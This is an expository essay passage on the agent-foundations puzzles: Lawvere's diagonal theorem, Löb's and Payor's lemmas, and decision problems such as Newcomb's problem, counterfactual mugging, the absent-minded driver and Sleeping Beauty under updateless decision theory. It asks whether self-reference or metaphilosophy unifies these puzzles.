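William Lawvere found a general form of the diagonal argument in 1969. Let f(x, y) be a table with entries from a set V and with rows and columns both labeled by a set A. If every function from A to V appears as a row, then every function α from V to V has a fixed point. Applying α to the diagonal entries gives the function p(y) = α(f(y, y)). By assumption, p is one of the rows, say row x, so f(x, y) = α(f(y, y)) for every y. Setting y = x gives f(x, x) = α(f(x, x)), so f(x, x) is a fixed point of α.

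Swapping "true" and "false" has no fixed point, so by the contrapositive of Lawvere's theorem, no table of truth values can have every possible row. This is Cantor's theorem that a set has more subsets than members. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates Lawvere's result without category theory, the abstract theory of mappings in which Lawvere proved it. Yanofsky holds that the scheme shows there are really no paradoxes, only limitations and the inconsistencies that follow if we ignore them.

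For the diagonal lemma, the rows and columns are formulas with one free variable. The entry in row x and column y is the sentence that applies formula x to formula y's code number, and α takes a sentence ψ to F(⌜ψ⌝). The table needs only the row that the proof uses, which exists because arithmetic can express substitution. The diagonal entries are the self-applications from the original proof of the lemma. Quining works the same way, with programs in place of formulas. *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab, lists the proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting theorem as further instances.

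The theorem only partly covers the GL solutions. The scheme yields a self-referring sentence, but proving that all solutions agree also requires Löb's theorem.

Kakutani's theorem, which yields the self-consistent probabilities and the reflective oracles, is not an instance of Lawvere's theorem. It assumes no table, and it places conditions on the shape of the space and the continuity of the map, which Lawvere's theorem does not. Its map also takes each point to a set of points rather than a single point.

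We also can't simply apply Lawvere's theorem to the numbers from 0 to 1. The function that adds 1/2 to every number below 1/2 and subtracts 1/2 from the rest has no fixed point, so no complete table with entries in this range exists. We could admit only continuous functions, but then we would have to construct a suitable table of all of them, which is a separate and harder problem. It has attracted some interest in agent foundations. *Fixed Points*, a collection of exercises and research on these theorems, includes one piece on "the converse Lawvere problem" and another that offers reflective oracles as a solution.

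Both theorems bear on the liar sentence, which diagonalization produces in either case. With only two truth values, negation has no fixed point, and Lawvere's argument leads to Tarski's limit on defining truth. With probabilities, negation takes x to 1 − x. This map is continuous and has the fixed point 1/2, which makes it possible to avoid the contradiction.

### How little it takes to get Löb's theorem

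The best argument that the proofs reflect a single phenomenon is that Löb's theorem is hard to avoid. Its proof uses nothing about arithmetic beyond the sentence L and the conditions D1, D2 and D3, so adding D3 and the self-referring sentences to any modal logic that obeys D1 and D2 is enough to prove the theorem.

Conversely, if we start from D1, D2 and the internal version of Löb's theorem, we can derive D3 by applying that theorem to "A and □A", and we get the self-referring sentences from the fixed-point theorem of GL.

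1. Suppose A. If B is provable, then A is provable, so □A holds and B is true. Hence A → (□B → B).
2. By D1 and D2, □A → □(□B → B).
3. The internal version of Löb's theorem turns the right-hand side into □B, which implies □□A.

Given D1 and D2, then, Löb's theorem is equivalent to self-reference together with D3. The theorem applies to any agent that can describe its own reasoning and verify its own proofs, whatever problem the agent is working on. On this reading, it's no coincidence that the problems of choice, trust and cooperation all led to it.

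A 2014 result of Shamkanov's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the connection with circular reasoning exact. A proof can be drawn as a tree, with the conclusion at the root and axioms at the tips of the branches. Shamkanov's system takes the logic that has D3 but not Löb's theorem and lets a branch end in an unproved statement if the same statement already occurs on that branch, nearer the root. The system is consistent, even though this looks like assuming what one wants to prove, and its circular proofs yield exactly the theorems of GL. The FairBots' reasoning, which seems circular to most people who meet it, is circular in this legitimate sense.

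Robert Solovay's completeness theorem of 1976 shows that if PA proves every arithmetical version of a modal formula, then GL proves the formula. So when a puzzle needs only "provable", "not", "and" and "or", a second mechanism could not supply any general law about provability that GL lacks. The same logic also fits many systems other than PA. The encyclopedia describes this as both a strength and a weakness, since GL does not distinguish between systems that differ in important ways, such as those with finitely many axioms and those with infinitely many.

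### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma is a counterexample because it gives cooperation without L or D3. A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves the lemma using possible worlds. Suppose that □(□x → x) → x is true at every world but x is false at some world u.

1. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false.
2. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world w where x is false.
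3. But □x is true at v, so x is true at every world that v sees, including w. This is a contradiction.

The argument works for any arrangement of worlds, even one with endless chains. According to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the proof of cooperation has to go two worlds deep with Payor's lemma and four with Löb's theorem.

In PA this changes little, since Payor's rule is equivalent to FairBot's and the programs still refer to themselves through their code.

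Outside PA, Payor's lemma may hold where Löb's theorem fails. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that equating trust with belief makes no sense for probabilities, because someone can be nearly certain that their estimate for x is accurate and still think x very unlikely. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* conjectures that some version of the lemma holds in many theories of self-referential probability, but calls its own theorem very limited evidence for this. If the conjecture is right, agents could cooperate by self-confirming reasoning in settings where Löb's theorem fails, which would make that theorem one of several routes to cooperation.

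Simulation is already an alternative to proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* recommends it for opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything.

### Can one construction explain too much?

All seven cases use diagonalization, since even the puzzles about probabilities and prices begin with a diagonal sentence. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) lists applications of Lawvere's diagonal argument beyond these cases, including the liar, the halting problem, Rice's theorem about what programs can decide about other programs, and John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines. The argument requires little more than the ability to form pairs. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) weakens these assumptions further and presents diagonal arguments that Lawvere's version doesn't cover.

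Diagonalization is too general to explain much about agents in particular. A self-reproducing machine depends on the same trick as the parent in the Löbian obstacle, but the problem of trusting its offspring doesn't arise. Löb's theorem is more informative because it also requires D3 and a premise of the form □φ → φ, but it accounts for only five of the seven cases. So far nobody has offered an explanation that is specific and also covers all seven.

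The repairs also suggest that the puzzles don't share a single mechanism. If they did, we would expect a repair for one to help with the others, but no assumption appears twice in the last column of the table. Some repairs even cause failures elsewhere. *Troll Bridge* calls it a "catch-22" that agents need the chicken rule and the troll exploits it. Treating the action as an intervention prevents the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, but it makes two identical programs defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

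The single-mechanism reading does imply one repair, which is to disable Löb's theorem by replacing proof with probability. This would rule out cooperation by proof, which depends on the theorem, but that kind of cooperation is fragile anyway. *Comparing Payor & Löb* objects that the choice between PA and PA+1 can decide whether two agents cooperate, even if the agents are nearly certain that both systems are sound.

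The repair also falls short in problems where Löb's theorem does harm. An agent that weighs probabilities still refuses to cross the troll's bridge, because it is certain of whatever PA proves, and this lets the Löbian proof back in. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* makes the same diagnosis when it traces Troll Bridge to agents that "respect logic". This failure is therefore consistent with a single mechanism behind the puzzles. The same explanation doesn't work for the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that obeys the reflection principle can still take the $5 without any Löbian proof.

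## What self-reference does not explain in these puzzles

If an agent can take the $5 without any Löbian proof, the puzzles may share a philosophical difficulty instead of a theorem. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), came to a similar view by working on the puzzles. Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes starting with anthropics, which is reasoning about your own place among observers, for example when you might be one of several copies. That proved so hard that Dai turned to decision theory to find out where probabilities come from. Decision theory proved hard too, so Dai turned to the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works, and it looked to Dai as if "all roads lead to metaphilosophy".

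### One ability or several problems

Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) treats philosophical ability as a single thing that needs explaining. There was no reason for evolution to select for it, and a mind could be highly intelligent without it. For example, an agent that maximizes expected utility from a fixed set of initial probabilities could never notice that those probabilities were a mistake. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai suggests that philosophy may be a slow but fully general way of solving problems. Because it is slow, people use it to look for a theory of decisions rather than to make individual ones.

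*My take on agent foundations* (2018) contains the boldest version of this claim. It tentatively suggests that rationality, philosophical competence and competence in metaphilosophy "blur into each other", so that enough of any one brings the other two. A reader objected that someone might discover a method for doing philosophy and be unable to carry it out, and that a robot whose philosophy module was connected only to a loudspeaker could explain rational action without acting rationally. The reader also thought that solving every open problem on MIRI's agenda would still not produce a philosophically competent AI.

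Demski and Garrabrant also see one subject here, but they think the agent's situation is what unifies it. They describe decision theory, world-models, trust in successors and conflict between an agent's parts as "different subproblems of the same unified concept". An agent inside its world is smaller than that world, so the world may contain copies of it. The agent is also made of parts, so it can change itself. Their list of problems about world-models includes both anthropics and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows).

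Dai also writes as though the problems were separate. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven, including anthropics, the meaning of logical counterfactuals and how UDT agents behave in games, and doesn't suggest that solving one would solve the rest.

These views make different predictions about puzzles that contain no diagonal sentence.

- If Löb's theorem or diagonalization is the source of the trouble, these puzzles should be easy, and knowing the theorem should leave little to dispute in the puzzles that do involve it.
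- If the puzzles all draw on one philosophical ability, they should stay hard without a diagonal sentence, and insight into one should help with the others.
- If they are separate formal problems, they should stay hard, but a solution to one should not carry over.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take just a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the player to leave the open box. Suppose the predictor is a psychologist who is right 99% of the time. If the choice is treated as evidence of the prediction, a player who takes only the closed box can expect $990,000, and a player who takes both can expect $11,000. But the psychologist has already decided whether to fill the closed box, and in either case taking both brings $1,000 more.

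Nothing in this problem refers to itself. The player doesn't read source code or search for proofs. By the first calculation, the psychologist only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for taking one box to be better. Philosophers have argued about the problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and Löb's theorem is irrelevant to their argument.

The winnings in Newcomb's problem don't settle whether taking one box is rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's critique *On Functional Decision Theory* begins with the standard view that being irrational sometimes leaves a person better off. Suppose someone with a secret would rather pay a blackmailer than be exposed, and the blackmailer knows this. A victim known to be stubborn enough to refuse whatever the consequences would never be threatened. On the standard view, that victim is better off but still irrational, and a player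 who takes one box and leaves with $1,000,000 may be irrational in the same way.

Demski and Garrabrant think that such problems are hard for "almost the same reason" as the self-referential ones, namely that something can predict the agent. The resemblance is closest when the predictor announces its prediction. The agent then has a response to each possible announcement, and a correct announcement is a fixed point of those responses. With two actions there are four patterns of response:

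| The agent's pattern | Announcements that would be correct |
|---|---|
| always take one box | "one box" |
| always take both | "both boxes" |
| do what the predictor announced | either |
| do the opposite | none |

The last row is the liar paradox again, and the agent can use it to make an announced prediction impossible. In the third row, the predictor controls the agent by choosing which correct prediction to announce. Self-reference explains which announcements are possible, but not which pattern the agent should adopt. It explains nothing in the original problem, where the predictor makes no announcement.

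### Paying after losing the toss

The coin-toss problem that came up with tiling is usually called counterfactual mugging. A predictor asks for money on heads, and on tails it pays out only to an agent that would have paid on heads. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post in which Dai proposed UDT, writes the problem as a short program with a price of $100 and a reward of $10,000. With these amounts, the predictor can again be very inaccurate, because paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of the reward on tails by more than one percentage point.

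UDT pays because it still counts the tails case after learning that the coin landed heads. A UDT agent has a list of programs that the world might be, and preferences about how each one runs. When it receives an input, it chooses the output that would make the whole collection run best, including the programs in which it receives some other input.

In ordinary cases the agent behaves as if it had learned, although this method sounds like a refusal to learn. Dai's example is an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time, where the agent scores points for accurate predictions. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same probabilities that ordinary updating gives. The two methods give different results only when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens after another.

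*Embedded Agency* describes a card game, equivalent to counterfactual mugging, in which the policy that is best on average can lose Alice money after a particular draw, even without a strange predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High, under a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws Low, showing the card reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows a Low card, Bob knows that a hidden card is High, and she loses $1 whenever it is. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, whereas always hiding the card costs 25 cents because Bob can't tell a High card from a Low one.

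*Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry, points out that agents following causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. These agents change their minds about paying after the coin toss, and that change involves no diagonal sentence.

### The absent-minded driver

A driver has to pass two identical-looking junctions on the way home. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4 and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can't remember whether they have already passed the first junction. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the puzzle in 1997 because planning ahead and deciding on the spot seem to give different answers.

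Suppose the driver continues with probability p at each junction. The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

Now the driver arrives at a junction and reconsiders. Someone with this plan always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so the chance that this is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60%. At the first junction, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². At the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The weighted average is

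0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. The driver has learned nothing new and yet wants to change the plan. Drivers who did so would average 1 instead of 4/3.

The calculation goes wrong by counting the decision twice. It lets one choice of p govern both junctions and also adds up the results from the standpoint of each junction. Either step would be fine without the other. A UDT agent treats the choice as governing both junctions and maximizes 4p − 3p² without considering which junction it is at. In 1997, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry proposed the alternative of choosing only for the current junction. If the driver continues here with probability q and assumes a probability of 2/3 at the other junction, the value is 0.6 × 2q + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6, whatever q is, so the driver has no reason to depart from 2/3.

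This repair does involve a fixed point. If the driver expects to continue at the other junction with a probability below 2/3, it is best to continue here for certain, and if the probability is above 2/3, to exit. Only 2/3 is self-consistent, as only 1/2 was for the probabilistic liar. So a self-consistent assignment can appear in a puzzle where nobody reasons about proofs or truth. But the difficulty in this puzzle was seeing what the driver's decision controls, not finding the fixed point.

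### Sleeping Beauty

Anthropics is the hardest case for the formal explanation, since it seems to have entered this group of puzzles through UDT and copies of agents, not through Löb's theorem. In its standard puzzle, Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and the experimenters toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is? Some people answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake. Others answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings follow heads.

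Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, sets the probability aside and asks what she should do. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy, for x dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. On tails she buys two. If all her winnings count, buying is worth

½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should pay up to about 67 cents. If the organizers honor only one ticket per experiment, she should pay up to 50 cents. The first limit looks like the bet of someone who gives heads a probability of 1/3 and the second like that of someone who gives it 1/2, but only the rules of the bet have changed.

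Beauty can also make the driver's mistake. Suppose she gives tails a probability of 2/3 because tails brings more awakenings, and then counts both tickets because she will make the same decision on both days. Her expected gain from buying at price x is then ⅓(−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x), which is positive up to 80 cents. At 75 cents she would buy and lose 12.5 cents per experiment on average. She has counted the second awakening twice, in her probability and in her winnings. The same correction works in both puzzles, which counts against the view that they are separate problems.

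Armstrong's theory contains a pattern that resembles Löb's theorem. *Anthropic decision theory*, which describes itself as the anthropic version of UDT, relies on "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how an agent's decision relates to the decisions of others that are true if the agents hold them. Similarly, a proof that FairBots cooperate would make them cooperate, and Löb's theorem supplies that proof. Armstrong's linkings confirm themselves without a diagonal sentence, and nothing like Löb's theorem forces agents to believe them, so the agents need some other reason to do so. In the theory, they promise openly to act on such linkings.

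Not everyone accepts that the probability question has gone away. Under UDT, rival approaches to anthropic reasoning become different preferences, and Dai wonders in the 2023 list whether that is right and where the preferences come from. In *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, a discussion of Dai's approach, one reader objects that morality should rest on a theory of knowledge, not be mixed with it. The reader proposes a choice between everyone getting one speck of dust in the eye if the world is large and everyone getting a hundred specks if it is small. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely and the large one has a trillion times as many people. Someone who wants the fewest specks in total picks the hundred specks in the small world, while someone who wants the fewest specks per person picks the single speck in the large one. An agent using UDT can act on either preference,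 but UDT doesn't determine which preference to have.

### Limited thought and several ways to agree

UDT handles Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, the absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty with one rule: choose as if your choice settles every occurrence of the same decision. The post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* argues that this lesson is simple and easy to separate from the surrounding discussion of AI. But the rule assumes that the agent can work out the consequences of each output, and real agents often can't. Dai's 2009 post adds a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about unfinished calculations, and calls the treatment of such uncertainty an open problem.

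Diagonalization shows that no program can decide every mathematical question and, in a refined form, that some decidable questions take any program a very long time. But these theorems don't help an agent with a minute to choose a chess move work out what to believe after a minute's thought. Logical inductors are a partial answer, but their guarantees hold only in the limit.

The problem is worse for UDT, because the agent also has to choose which mathematical facts to treat as unknown. One version of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with whether the millionth digit of π is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent would commit to paying if it turned out odd. Once the agent finds that the digit is odd, it knows that the digit could never have been even. To honor its earlier commitment, it has to decide how much mathematics its earlier self knew, and Dai reports that the most obvious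 way of extending UDT to such cases may not work.

Games among several agents also remain open. Suppose two programs must split $10 and get nothing if their demands total more than that. A split of $9 and $1 is an equilibrium, and so is an even one, and Löb's theorem doesn't settle who should get the $9. Each program gains by committing to demand $9 before the other has finished thinking, but if both do, both get nothing. Dai calls this the commitment races problem. An agent that thinks longer can do worse, because it may discover the other's commitment and find that giving in is now its best reply.

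Another item on Dai's list concerns a population of UDT agents with a few causal decision theorists among them. They meet in random pairs for one Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody can tell who is who. With the usual payoffs and 10% causal agents, a UDT agent that cooperates averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a causal agent defects and averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT agents are still right by their own standard, since they would get only 1 if they all defected. But they do worse than the causal agents, which is embarrassing for UDT because its supporters often point out that its followers end up rich in Newcomb's problem.

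### What the theorems leave undecided

As in these examples, knowing the theorem doesn't settle the formal puzzles. Löb's theorem establishes that a certain program takes the $5, but not what it would have received for taking the $10, which is the question the program got wrong. Demski and Garrabrant note that the right answer is easy to write down from outside, because whoever sets up the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "with a hole for the agent". They consider making that division most of the work. The agent has to make it from inside, and the theorems in the earlier sections don't show how.

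Experience doesn't always show an agent which question its decision is about either, since random exploration reveals only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In another example, an agent that explores applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might excuse a random theft as a one-off lapse, but wouldn't hire an agent that steals as a policy. "What happens if I steal on a whim?" and "What happens if I am someone who steals?" both have definite answers. The agent has to judge which of the two its decision is about, and the absent-minded driver has to make a similar judgment about the junctions.

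Other puzzles also raise questions that analyzing the self-reference does not settle, so the prediction that little would remain to dispute is wrong. In Troll Bridge, Eisenstat's proof shows what the agent will do, but people still disagree about whether refusing to cross is sane. The Löbian obstacle rules out one kind of trust in a successor but doesn't show which weaker kind is enough. Caie and Campbell-Moore agree about the arithmetic of the sentence "my probability for this is below one half" and disagree about whether a rational person's probabilities must be coherent.

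### Are these only choices of definition?

One reply is that these disputes are about words. Once we define "would", "rational" and "trust", the answers follow, and people may choose any definitions they like. *My take on agent foundations* offers a respectable version of this reply by comparing philosophy to science, with our intuitions about a concept as the data and a definition as the hypothesis. The definition of a logical inductor, for example, fits most of the properties that people had wanted from beliefs about mathematics. A skeptic in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* goes further and suggests that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences.

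The reply is most convincing for Sleeping Beauty. Once she knows which tickets count, people who answer 1/2 and people who answer 1/3 can agree on every bet, and little seems left to dispute. The reply is less convincing for counterfactual mugging. We can define rational choice so that refusing is rational, but an agent that follows this definition will want to rewrite itself before the toss, and that remains true of the agent whatever we call rational. Still, someone who holds the standard view that Schwarz describes can accept this fact and deny that it matters, so it doesn't force anyone to adopt a particular definition.

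The reply hardly works for the five-and-ten problem. Everyone agrees that the agent should take the $10, so there are no rival definitions to choose between. We lack a definition that an agent can apply to itself without already knowing the boundary between itself and the world. Demski and Garrabrant grant that counterfactuals may be subjective, something an agent invents. They think the puzzle would still remain, because people do something when they consider the bill they aren't going to take, and nobody can yet write down what it is.

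That supports the claim that a philosophical difficulty remains after the mathematics is done, but it gives much less support to the claim that a single ability would resolve it. Dai's evidence for such an ability is largely historical, such as the progress from having no concept of probability to having theories of expected utility. This shows that people can make progress on confusing questions, but several different skills could have produced it. The skeptic's other complaint is that metaphilosophy is so broad that thinking hard enough about any problem leads there. Dai nearly concedes this by saying that anyone can get there by starting from a nontrivial problem and repeatedly asking where its methods come from. If so, puzzles about consciousness or the foundations of physics involve the same ability, and it can't explain why Newcomb's problem belongs with Sleeping Beauty in particular.

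The agent's situation explains that pairing better, because in each puzzle the same choice occurs more than once. The player chooses at the boxes and also in the predictor's model, the driver chooses at two junctions, and Beauty chooses on two mornings. This is why an insight about double counting carries over from the driver to Beauty. The repetition also fits Demski and Garrabrant's account, in which a world larger than the agent has room for copies of it. But it doesn't determine what the agent should believe halfway through a calculation, or how to split the $10.
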